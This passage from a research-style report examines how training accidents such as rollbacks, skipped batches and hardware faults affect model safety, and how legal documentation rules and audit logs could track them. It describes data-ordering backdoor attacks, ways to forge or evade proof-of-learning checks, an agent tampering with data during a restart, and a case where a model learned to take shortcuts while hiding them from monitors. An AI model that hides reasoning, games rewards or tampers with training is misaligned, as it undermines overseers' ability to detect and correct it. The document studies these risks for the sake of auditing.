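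Chang and colleagues corrected their correlations for sampling noise, which any test of refusal must also account for. If a model refuses a prompt half the time, an estimate of that rate from 20 answers has a standard error of 11 percentage points. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that refusal decisions flipped 19.4% of the time on average at a temperature of 1, which makes answers more random, and 7.8% at a temperature of 0. Fine-tuning adds more variation. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds differed by up to 8 percentage points in how often the model refused harmless requests, and by up to 2.3 points in how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones.

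There do not seem to be comparable studies of deception, or of how models act as agents, across repeated pre-training runs.

### The case that these events are noise

The noise view is most convincing for a plain restart after a machine failure, because the failure is unrelated to what the model is learning. The training recipe stays the same and only the rounding differs. The restarted run may produce a different model than an uninterrupted run would have, but neither model is more typical of the recipe.

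The same argument applies to an occasional skip, as long as the skipped batches resemble the rest. Removing a few hundred random batches from a well-shuffled dataset leaves a random sample of nearly the same size. The stable scores in *PolyPythias* suggest that such accidents rarely make a model noticeably better or worse. Fehlauer and colleagues' results suggest that larger models have some tendency to return to similar predictions.

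This view is compatible with Chang and colleagues' results. It treats a restart as another fair draw from the models a recipe can produce, and those models may differ. A restart would then hardly matter to someone judging whether the recipe is sound. It can still change which prompts the resulting model refuses, so test results from one run may not hold for another.

### The case that some effects are systematic

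Unlike machine failures, rollbacks are decisions engineers make after seeing how the run is going. The engineers discard a branch whose loss spiked and keep one whose loss stayed stable. If branches that spike tend to produce models with some trait, repeated rollbacks make that trait rarer in finished models.

Suppose that 80% of the continuations from a certain checkpoint spike. A trait, such as refusing too many harmless requests, appears in 30% of the models from branches that spike and 50% of those from branches that don't. If engineers always kept the first branch, the chance of the trait would be

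0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34%.

If they retried until a branch didn't spike, it would be 50%. If the trait were equally common in both groups, the rollbacks would make no difference.

Selection of this kind clearly happens. In the first phase of *K2-Horizon*'s largest run, most spike episodes were on branches that the team later erased. In *K2-V2*, the team judged spikes on abandoned branches against the normal loss of the branch that succeeded. We don't know whether spiking is associated with any particular behaviour.

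Some evidence links loss spikes to benchmark scores. Van der Wal and colleagues found only two runs that scored more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both had 410 million parameters, and they were the only runs of that size with loss spikes. Statistics of their weights had begun to look unusual long before their scores fell, so the spikes may have been a symptom of a deeper problem. The selection argument holds either way, because discarding runs with the symptom also discards runs with the underlying problem. Here, selection would probably favour more capable models, which is what engineers want.

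Branches of one run may differ less than this comparison suggests, since they share all their training up to the checkpoint. Selecting among them through rollbacks also can't produce a trait that none of them would have had. The argument is sound in principle, but no one has measured how this selection affects refusal, honesty or any other safety-relevant behaviour.

#### Skipping a particular kind of data

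Engineers skip batches near a rise in loss, so the skipped data isn't a random sample. These rises may happen more often with unusual code, rare languages or repetitive text. Repeated skips could then leave a model with less training on the material it predicts worst. The system in *Every FLOP Counts* avoids this by using skipped batches later, which changes only the order of the data.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested how much a small amount of data can matter. They copied a one-billion-parameter model after it had trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on 500 million tokens of a different kind of data, such as web text, mathematics or discussions of unsafe requests. All copies then received the same instruction training and the same training on human preferences.

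After instruction training, the copies behaved almost identically. Further training that rewarded helpfulness then reduced refusals of harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained on web text and by 24.0 points in the copy trained on safety text. The gap was similar when the further training used arithmetic problems instead. A safety test straight after instruction training would not have shown this difference.

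The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests, and an automated check showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the models' answers were.

The effect faded quickly as the special data became a smaller share of training:

| Share of earlier training | Refusal preserved, compared with web text |
|---|---|
| 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 0.099% | 3.0 points, varying by 4.5 between seeds |
| 0.0125% | About 0.5 points |

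An ordinary skip should matter much less than these numbers suggest, because it removes a tiny share of the data, the removed text is mixed, and a great deal of training usually follows. A skip near the end of training would be more concerning, because developers often use small, carefully chosen datasets at that stage. Lu and colleagues did not test removing batches in response to a loss spike, so their evidence is indirect.

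#### Changing the learning rate

A permanent cut in the learning rate is the hardest of these events to dismiss as noise, because it changes the size of every later update and the rest of the run follows a different recipe. Repeating the original recipe with new seeds would show how much results vary without the cut, but not what the altered recipe produces on average. Nobody trained a second copy of OPT-175B without its repeated learning-rate cuts, so their effect on the model's behaviour is unknown.

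A different learning rate doesn't necessarily make the model worse or less safe. Developers choose the original rate partly by trial and error, and the new one may be better. But the finished model is no longer typical of what the published recipe produces.

### Steering a model through data order

The order of the data can affect a model even when its content doesn't change. To see why, consider training on two batches with plain gradient descent. If L₁ and L₂ are their losses, the final weights are approximately

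θ − η(∇L₁ + ∇L₂) + η²H₂∇L₁

where θ is the starting weights, η is the learning rate, ∇L₁ and ∇L₂ are the gradients at the start, and H₂ is the curvature of the second batch's loss. The first two terms are the same in either order. The last becomes η²H₁∇L₂ if the batches change places.

For example, suppose a single weight x starts at 0, batch A has loss ½x² and batch B has loss ½(x − 1)². At a learning rate of 0.1, training on A and then B moves the weight to 0.1, while training on B and then A moves it to 0.09. The weight ends up slightly closer to the minimum of whichever batch came last. At a learning rate of 0.01, the difference between the two orders shrinks from 0.01 to 0.0001.

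Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed that an attacker can make these small differences add up. In their attacks, a second model estimates the loss on each example, and the attacker uses those losses to arrange the data. They tried this on two image classifiers and a model that sorts news articles by topic:

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 images | Accuracy on news topics |
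|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Changing the order of whole batches | 78–80% | 51–54% | 90–92% |
| Regrouping examples into new batches | 26–31% | 18–31% | 57–89% |

The last row gives each model's best result. The image classifiers reached theirs in the first pass through the data, while the attacker was still watching, and their accuracy then fell to about the level of guessing. In one case, accuracy was still 3% lower 90 passes after a single bad pass.

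The team also used ordinary images to plant a backdoor, which makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears. With one pattern and full access to the model, the attack produced the chosen answer on 91% of test images, compared with about 10% without an attack. With another pattern, the figure was only 34%. These attacks replaced the contents of some batches as well as changing the order, so some images could appear repeatedly and others not at all.

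This shows that the order and grouping of clean data can steer a small model, but not that accidental changes have the same power. The classifiers saw their data 50 to 200 times, while language models see most of their text only a few times. An attacker also chose the order deliberately. Moving whole batches is the closest match to a skip or a repeated stretch of data, and it barely affected the news classifier.

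Two newer results help separate the effects of random and deliberate data order. Chang and colleagues found that sharing only a data order did not make runs detectably more similar in what they refused. The correlation was 0.822 for those runs and 0.823 for runs that shared neither data order nor starting weights. But when Lu and colleagues trained models on the same two blocks of text in opposite orders, later training weakened refusal much less in the models trained on the safety text last. On one set of harmful requests, refusal fell by 2.6 percentage points in those models and 12.7 in the others.

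Random reordering therefore looks like noise, while a consistent arrangement can have an effect. Removing batches because of their loss is not random, and Shumailov and colleagues' attacker also used loss. But removal is a far weaker intervention because it affects few batches and nobody chooses them to produce a particular result.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a language model to completion both with and without a loss spike, rollback or skip and compared how the resulting models behave. The nearest available material is the spike checkpoints that LLM360 released with its first K2 model. These cover two major loss spikes, and each checkpoint has a matching normal one from the same point in training. The first spike lasted about 34 checkpoints.

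Researchers could give each pair the same safety training and test how the models behave, but there seems to be no published analysis of this kind. Such a test would be a useful start, but there are only two spikes, and with one normal branch for comparison, researchers couldn't tell the effect of a spike from ordinary variation between clean runs.

A proper experiment would copy a run at several points, early and late, and continue each copy many times. Some continuations would have no event, to measure clean-run variation. The others would each include one event and have a suitable comparison:

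| Event | Comparison | Existing evidence on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Restart on a different number of chips | Continuing on the same chips | Same-seed reruns, but only from the first step |
| Spike, with training continued to the end | Replays from the same checkpoint that don't spike | None |
| Skipping batches around a spike | Skipping as many random batches | Indirect, from different final data |
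| Lower learning rate after a spike | The same cut without a spike, and no cut | None |
| Silent fault at a realistic rate | The same steps on healthy machines | None on refusal, honesty or agents |

Testing the selection argument requires finishing the branches that spike, which developers normally abandon. Rounding can determine which replays spike, almost as if researchers had assigned the spikes at random. When responding to a spike, researchers should choose at random among rolling back, skipping data and lowering the learning rate. Otherwise, engineers might use the stronger remedies on the worst spikes and make those remedies look harmful.

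Every finished model would then need the same safety training, repeated with several seeds. Lu and colleagues' results suggest testing before and after each stage. The tests should cover refusal, honesty and behaviour as an agent, with many answers sampled for each prompt.

The number of runs depends on the smallest effect worth finding. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

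n = 15.7 × (σ / δ)²

models, where σ is the standard deviation between models in the same group. Chang and colleagues' figure of 3.44 percentage points for σ gives 21 models per group for a 3-point difference in refusal, and 186 for a 1-point difference. Copies of one run probably vary less than this, so fewer might be enough.

The experiment would take a lot of computing for a university but a modest amount for a large developer. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours on NVIDIA's A100 chip. Two groups of 21 continuations from the halfway point would take 42 × 7,500 = 315,000 hours, not counting any safety training. Meta used about 67 times as many GPU-hours, on faster chips, in 54 days of training Llama 3. A first version with one-billion-parameter models would need much less computing, but it couldn't settle whether larger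 models are more stable.

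## What developers must record and what they publish

Tracing a model's behaviour to a rollback or a faulty chip requires a record of the event. European law requires developers to document how they trained a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, but its documentation requirements do not mention restarts, rollbacks, skipped batches or hardware faults. California's law covers safety assessments and serious harm rather than the course of training, and New York has aligned its law with California's. Developers therefore mostly decide for themselves what records to keep and what to publish.

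### Logs of use and records of training

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically while they operate. For example, a system that identifies people from their biometric data must record when each use began and ended and which database it searched. The rule takes effect in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The resulting logs might show that a system gave a harmful answer on a certain day, but not that engineers had skipped 400 batches while training the underlying model.

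The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That exclusion remains in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act with the changes of July 2026. A rollback during training therefore creates no documentation duty when it happens. The documentation must be ready at release, when the engineers may be relying on whatever notes they kept.

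### The EU's documentation duty

The main duty is in the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, which incorporates the July 2026 amendments. Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation that covers the training process, keep it up to date, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The minimum contents are in *Annex XI*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, hosts online. Several items concern training:

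- the design of the training process, with the key choices and the reasons for them
- the data, including how the provider obtained and selected it
- the computation used, the training time and "other relevant details related to the training"

The last phrase is broad enough to include a rollback or a hardware fault, but the Annex doesn't define "relevant" and lets the level of detail vary with the model's size and risk. A developer could reasonably argue that a plain restart isn't relevant because it leaves the recipe unchanged, but that argument is much weaker for a permanent cut in the learning rate.

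The Commission can amend the Annex without a new act of parliament as technology develops, so it could add training events to the list.

### The form and its limits

Most of the practical detail is in the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must find another way to show the Commission that it complies. The Future of Life Institute hosts two of the Code's chapters, the *Transparency Chapter* for general-purpose models and the *Safety & Security Chapter* for the most powerful ones.

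Signatories to the first chapter must document at least the items in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. The form recommends about 400 words on the training process and 200 on how and why the provider made its key design choices. Its sample answer summarizes a planned recipe, in which a model is trained with Adam in two stages, first on a large body of text and then on human preferences. The form has no field for restarts, rollbacks, skipped batches or hardware faults, and it omits the Annex's phrase about other relevant details.

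Some of these events would change the totals that the form requires, but by too little to show at the required precision. Providers give the AI Office the amount of training data to at least two significant figures. The largest K2-Horizon model was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Skipping 400 of its batches would have removed 13.4 billion tokens, and the total rounds to 15 trillion with or without them.

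The computation figure is more sensitive to discarded training. If the accepted trajectory took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations and the team discarded one-seventh of all its training, as Marin's team did, the full total would be 2.8 × 10²⁵. The form does not specify which number to give, although the provider must describe how it measured or estimated the figure. Even the larger number wouldn't show whether the extra computation was used for one abandoned stage or forty short replays.

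On a plain reading, the form would treat the main kinds of event as follows:

| Event | Closest item in the form | Likely to appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Planned change of data mix between phases | Main stages of training | Yes |
| Permanent cut in the learning rate | Key design choices | Only if the developer considers it a key choice |
| New component added partway through | Design of the model | The component probably would, the date perhaps not |
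| Rollback | Computation and training time | At most as part of a total |
| Skipped batches | Amount of data, data curation | Rarely |
| Silent data corruption | None | No |

Signatories must keep old versions of this documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. The chapter does not mention the logs or checkpoints behind the documentation, so a team could delete most of its checkpoints during training, as the K2 team did, and still meet this commitment.

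The form's description of training is meant for the AI Office and national authorities, who must keep it confidential and may request only what is strictly necessary for their work. Companies that build products on the model receive other parts of the form but not this description. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing the information but does not require it.

The AI Office can also ask for additional information it needs for its work. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include such requests, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). An official could therefore ask a developer for a list of rollbacks, but the developer has no clear duty to have kept one.

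Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this documentation duty unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter per token. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 23.6 billion active parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens in pre-training and mid-training, which gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the threshold. The model may therefore be exempt, although its training run is one of the best documented.

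### Extra duties for the most powerful models

Developers of models with systemic risk have further obligations. The experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed these would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

Before release, signatories must write a Model Report for the AI Office. It describes at a high level how they developed the model, including its training method and data, and how these differ from those of their other models. Unlike the documentation form, signatories must send the report without waiting for a request. But a developer can omit a rollback because the description only has to be high-level, and the report's main purpose is to explain why the model's risks are acceptable.

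The reason for a rollback can determine whether the Code covers it. Signatories must run lighter safety evaluations during development and keep track of key decisions in their assessment and mitigation of systemic risk. If a team abandoned a branch because a checkpoint failed one of these evaluations, that would probably count as a key decision. Abandoning the branch because the loss had passed 1.2 probably wouldn't count, though it would also affect which model the developer releases.

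Another provision requires signatories to reduce the risk that an insider, or an AI model, sabotages training. They must check the training data for signs of tampering or find another way to achieve the same aim. Checking the data might expose poisoned documents, but it might miss the kind of attack that Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated, in which the attacker changed only the order of ordinary data. Detecting that attack would require a record of the order in which the model actually received its batches.

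### Whether a training fault is a reportable incident

*Article 55* requires developers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents. This duty is separate from the one for high-risk systems in Article 73, as the European Commission (2025) explains in its draft guidance on Article 73.

The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. An AI system must malfunction, or be involved in an incident, in a way that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

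- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A loss spike or faulty GPU that only wastes training time does not meet this definition. Neither does a fault that corrupts a model, if the developer notices and discards the model before anyone uses it. Under the Code, a situation that could have become a serious incident would be a "near miss". Signatories must take near misses into account when they reassess risk, but need to report them only in connection with an actual serious incident.

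The developer's duties change if a damaged model later causes harm. Suppose silent data corruption weakened a model's refusals, and the released model then gave advice that contributed to a death. The developer would have to send an initial report within ten days of learning of the model's involvement. That report must describe the chain of events as far as the developer knows it. A final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, must analyse the root cause and the factors that contributed to the model's output, which would include the corruption.

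In practice, the developer would probably not know about it, because silent faults are hard to trace without old checkpoints. One of the Code's recitals warns that relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a developer learns of an incident, and concludes that record-keeping has to start earlier. But the measures that follow do not apply this to training events. They require signatories to keep their incident documentation for at least five years, which doesn't help if the relevant checkpoint was never part of it.

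### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to publish a transparency report before or at release. Every report must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the involvement of outside evaluators. None of the required items describes the training process.

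These larger developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by people inside or outside the company. This requirement is unlikely to cover changes to weights caused by a defective chip, because a chip is not a "party". However, if a developer chose to promise in its framework that it would log rollbacks and hardware faults, the law would require it to do so.

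Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This could happen during training, but the developer would be reporting the deception rather than any fault in the run.

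Even when a fault contributes to a critical incident, the report may not reveal it. California's reporting system is only required to collect the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The state does not require a root cause analysis, as the EU does. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page on the office's website, describes the confidential portal for submitting reports. The office must report to the legislature every year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports, a state register.

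The retention rule is also narrow. A developer that removes sensitive passages from a document it publishes under the law must keep the full text for five years, but the rule gives it no reason to write about training events.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, lists the required contents of an incident report in full, and they are the same four items as in California. The reporting deadline is 72 hours, which is shorter than California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

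New York's law may be easier to extend because it gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the department can consider further reporting or publication requirements, which could in principle cover training.

### What developers publish by choice

Voluntary disclosure ranges from complete logs to almost nothing. The K2 team is one of the more open developers, having published training logs from 58 runs across its six models, including eight runs for the largest. *K2-Horizon* notes that developers who release their weights rarely release the data, intermediate states and decisions behind them. Marin and BigScience also published much of this material.

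Meta's release of the OPT-175B logbook in 2022 shows that a large company can publish such records. Meta AI said it was following publication guidelines from the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group, and guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. It wanted to help other researchers build on the work and to show how much human effort a run takes when the hardware or the training becomes unstable. It did not give safety auditing as a reason.

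Meta's later report on Llama 3 and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mostly give totals for such events. The totals show that the events happened and roughly how much training time was lost, but readers can't connect any event to a particular checkpoint.

DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, states that the team had no irrecoverable loss spikes and performed no rollbacks. This claim is specific enough to check against the training logs, so it is more useful than no disclosure. But a run could fit that description and still have had many restarts, spikes that recovered, changed settings and undetected hardware faults. For DeepSeek-V4, the company did not say how often its automatic rollbacks occurred, so the two reports can't be compared on this point.

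In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, an early example of limited disclosure, OpenAI said it would give no details of the model's architecture, hardware, training computation, dataset construction or training method, citing competition and safety. A developer that withholds its training method has little occasion to describe departures from it.

Outside assessments of AI companies don't necessarily fill this gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), for example, concerns how companies report serious incidents and refers to the EU Code's rules on timelines, harm and root causes. A company could follow those rules without ever disclosing a rollback or a faulty chip, unless someone had traced a serious incident to it.

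## Should these events be logged for safety audits?

Current law largely lets developers decide whether to log rollbacks, skipped data and hardware faults. The case for logging them depends on what safety auditors, who check a developer's safety claims from outside the training team, could learn from the log but not from the finished model.

### What an auditor could do with a log

A log could help auditors explain a model's odd behaviour. Suppose an auditor finds that a model rarely refuses harmful requests in one language. If the log shows that engineers skipped 400 batches near the end of training, the auditor can check whether those batches held much text in that language. Even if they did, that would only suggest a cause, because refusal also varies between runs of the same training recipe.

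If engineers find a faulty GPU, they could also use a log of which machines worked on which steps to identify the checkpoints that GPU might have corrupted.

Auditors could use the same record to check that the developer followed its stated recipe, if it shows what the software did rather than what the engineers intended. During OPT-175B's training, one of the changed settings never took effect, and Marin's cluster used an old copy of data that the team had already corrected in its code. A reliable log would therefore record the settings from the running job and a hash of each data file as the job opens it. A hash is a short string that changes if anything in the file changes.

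The fourth use is to detect a change disguised as a routine restart. An engineer, or an AI agent with access to the cluster, could alter the training data while relaunching a job after a crash. Relaunches at ByteDance often came with new code or settings, so a change at that moment wouldn't look unusual. Software can compare the hashes of the code, settings and data before and after each relaunch. In a plain restart, they all match and the run continues from the right place in the data. If any hash differs, someone or something changed the run, even if the event was logged as a routine restart.

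### The Gemini 4 Argon case and similar accidents

The closest documented case of a training accident that changed a model's behaviour comes from Google. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalised the model for getting a good score without properly doing the task. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

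According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase is in the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop therefore seems to reflect how much the model wrote about shortcuts more than how many it mentioned.

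Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. No one has published a similar comparison for a loss spike or a rollback. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so these figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon.

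The cause was an error in the reward, not a loss spike or a faulty chip. A misapplied penalty pushes the model's reasoning in a particular direction at every update, which a restart after a crash does not do. The case is therefore a stronger reason to log what the reward code did than to log restarts. It still shows that an accident can make a model look better on a common safety measure while its behaviour gets worse.

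OpenAI built a system to detect whether graders had seen a model's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning, during training. It scanned past training runs and found that this had happened by accident with several released models, according to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. OpenAI found no clear effect on how well the reasoning revealed misbehaviour, and it repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, to check. A developer can run a scan like this only if it has kept enough records of old runs.

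A technical error at Anthropic exposed the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, and had already affected two earlier models before anyone noticed. Anthropic reports finding errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that developers need ways to confirm that training went as planned, especially as AI systems take over more of the work.

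According to the article, inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of inputs are affected, the chance of missing the error in all 100 is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. But an earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. An automatic record of what each grader received could reveal both errors, because software can check every case.

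Redwood's argument is about rewards and monitoring, not loss spikes, rollbacks or faulty chips. It extends naturally to interventions, which people can get wrong in similar ways. It applies less well to plain restarts, which don't change the training recipe.

### Verifying a run by repeating parts of it

An auditor may not want to take a developer's log on trust. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposes a log that someone else can check, mainly so that developers can prove they trained a model and didn't steal it. The developer saves checkpoints along with the data and settings used between them. A verifier then loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the saved copy.

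*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the formal condition. A log is valid if every recorded stretch of training satisfies

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, x̂ᵢ)) ≤ ε

where θᵢ is the saved weights, x̂ᵢ is the data used next, g is the training procedure, d is the distance between two sets of weights, and ε is the allowed error. Honest replays can differ slightly because of rounding, so ε usually can't be zero. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the verifier sets the limit above the error of an honest replay but far below the distance between two separate runs of the same recipe.

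Verifiers can save computation by checking only some of the stretches between checkpoints. A run of 450,000 steps with a checkpoint every 250 steps has 1,800 stretches. If a developer misreported 90 of them, checking 59 at random would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one, using 3.3% of the original training computation. If the developer misreported only one, the same check would find it 3.3% of the time.

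#### Attacks on proof-of-learning

The allowed error makes cheating possible. The distance between two checkpoints reduces billions of weights to a single number, so several different checkpoints can pass the same test, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out. A developer may also be able to replace the data in the log with other data that produces almost the same updates, which *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* calls forgeability. A log can therefore pass the test without proving which text the model trained on.

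Another weakness is how verifiers choose which stretches of training to check. Some check the largest updates, on the theory that a forger who skips most of the training has to make big jumps between checkpoints. This suits a case where a thief has stolen a model. A safety auditor is more likely to face a developer who did train the model but misreported a small part of the run, and that part may not include any large updates.

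A verifier that checks the largest updates will also pick out accidents, because loss spikes, optimizer resets and hardware faults can all produce unusually large updates. Without a log entry, these accidents could look like forgery.

The check can pass even if a rollback was not logged. If the developer saved every checkpoint on the accepted trajectory and recorded the right data, each stretch between checkpoints will replay correctly, but the verifier will learn nothing about the erased branch. The check fails if the engineers skipped data without recording it, or if two checkpoints have the same step number and the log contains the wrong one. The largest K2-Horizon model probably had two states at step 199,500, one from before a rollback and one from after it. A replay from the wrong one would not match the next checkpoint.

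An unlogged hardware fault can also make the check fail, because a replay on healthy hardware will not reproduce the error. If the fault is logged, the distance between the replay and the saved checkpoint shows how far the fault moved the weights, as long as rounding differences are much smaller.

#### Snapshots taken by the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a system that would let governments check whether large training runs follow agreed rules. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in memory, for inspectors to retrieve later. Developers would keep enough information about each run to prove how it produced those snapshots. Governments would monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could train a large model on chips that inspectors don't know about.

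Rollbacks matter more here, because chips would take snapshots of erased branches as well. Marin 32B discarded about one in seven of the tokens it processed in its main stages. If chips saved ten snapshots at random moments in such a run, the chance that at least one came from discarded training would be

1 − (6/7)¹⁰ ≈ 79%.

A developer that logged only the training steps it kept after a rollback couldn't explain a snapshot from the discarded steps, and an inspector might reasonably suspect a second, undeclared run. A snapshot taken after an unrecorded hardware fault could raise the same suspicion, since nobody could reproduce it from the declared data and settings.

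#### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) focuses on showing which data produced a model. In one method, the developer commits to a random seed in advance so that it can't choose a convenient data order later. Another method uses the fact that models temporarily overfit slightly to recent training data, so a model's loss should be slightly lower on a batch it has just trained on than on similar text it hasn't seen.

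An unlogged skip would fail both tests. In the earlier example, engineers returned to step 10,000 and skipped 400 batches, so the next 250 steps used batches 10,401 to 10,650. If the log still listed batches 10,001 to 10,250, the model would show no sign of having just trained on them. The run would also have departed from the batch order the developer committed to. A plain restart would pass both tests, and so would many hardware faults, because a small error in the weights needn't affect how well the model fits recent text.

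#### Exact reproduction

An auditor can check a training run more strictly if a replay matches the original bit for bit. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) achieved exact matches across three types of NVIDIA GPU. In their method, the developer trains at higher precision than needed, rounds intermediate results, and records the rounding decisions that another GPU might make differently. The researchers tested it on an image classifier and a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, both much smaller than current models. ByteDance already makes its production runs deterministic, so an auditor using the same hardware and software could get exact matches without this method.

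If exact matches are possible, the two sides can compare hashes instead of weights. If the final hashes differ, they compare the hashes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. They would need about 19 comparisons to find the first mismatched step among 450,000, but someone would have to repeat the run to produce the second set of hashes.

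One unlogged fault or data skip would make every later hash differ. The search would find the step where the hashes first differed, but it couldn't show whether a chip had failed or someone had changed the run. The auditor needs a record of what happened at that step to tell which.

### A sample log entry

The example below is based on a real rollback of the largest K2-Horizon model, after its loss spiked repeatedly near step 199,540. The step numbers and the trigger come from *K2-Horizon*, and the other details are invented.

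| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Rollback 27, 02:40 UTC on day 71 |
| Phase and branch | Phase 1; branch 112 ends, branch 113 begins |
| Last step trained | 199,543 |
| Checkpoint restored | Step 196,000, saved on branch 104 |
| Checkpoint hash | One 64-character hash covering weights, optimizer state and data position |
| Training discarded | 3,543 steps, about 119 billion tokens |
| Trigger | Loss spiked in five of the six replays that reached step 199,538 |
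| Decided by | On-call engineer, by name; the automatic monitor had only retried the latest checkpoint |
| Data skipped | None |
| Settings and code changed | None; hashes match those of branch 112 |
| Machines removed | One, after a failed memory test |
| Reason | The checkpoint at step 199,500 may already be unstable. Hardware fault not ruled out |
| Outcome, added later | Passed step 199,542 without a spike; new spikes near step 199,860 |
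| Previous entry | Hash of rollback 26's entry |

Software could fill in every field except the reason and perhaps the trigger. The last field, a hash of the previous entry, makes tampering easier to detect, because changing an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

The reason logged for each event should include what the engineers were unsure about, because a confident note such as "bad batch" might stop an auditor from looking for a faulty chip.

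#### Storage

An entry like this takes a few kilobytes, even with a list of the settings in use. At 4 kilobytes each, entries for the model's 40 pre-training rollbacks would take 160 kilobytes.

Keeping every checkpoint would take far more space. A full checkpoint of BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, is 2.3 terabytes, according to Hugging Face. Saving one every 250 steps over K2-Horizon's 450,000 steps would produce

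(450,000 / 250) × 2.3 TB = 4,140 TB,

or about 4 petabytes, roughly a trillion times the size of one log entry. This estimate combines one model's checkpoint size with another's length of training. The largest K2-Horizon model has about twice as many parameters as BLOOM, so its own total would be nearer 8 petabytes, and checkpoints from erased branches would add to that.

Storing four petabytes is expensive, but a large developer could afford it. It would cost about $83,000 a month at an assumed $20 per terabyte per month. Keeping only BLOOM's 16-bit weights (329 gigabytes per checkpoint) would reduce the total to about 0.6 petabytes, but nobody could replay training exactly without the optimizer state.

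A cheaper plan would keep three things:

- a hash of every checkpoint, about 58 kilobytes in total
- every 5,000th checkpoint, as the K2 team usually did, or 90 in all
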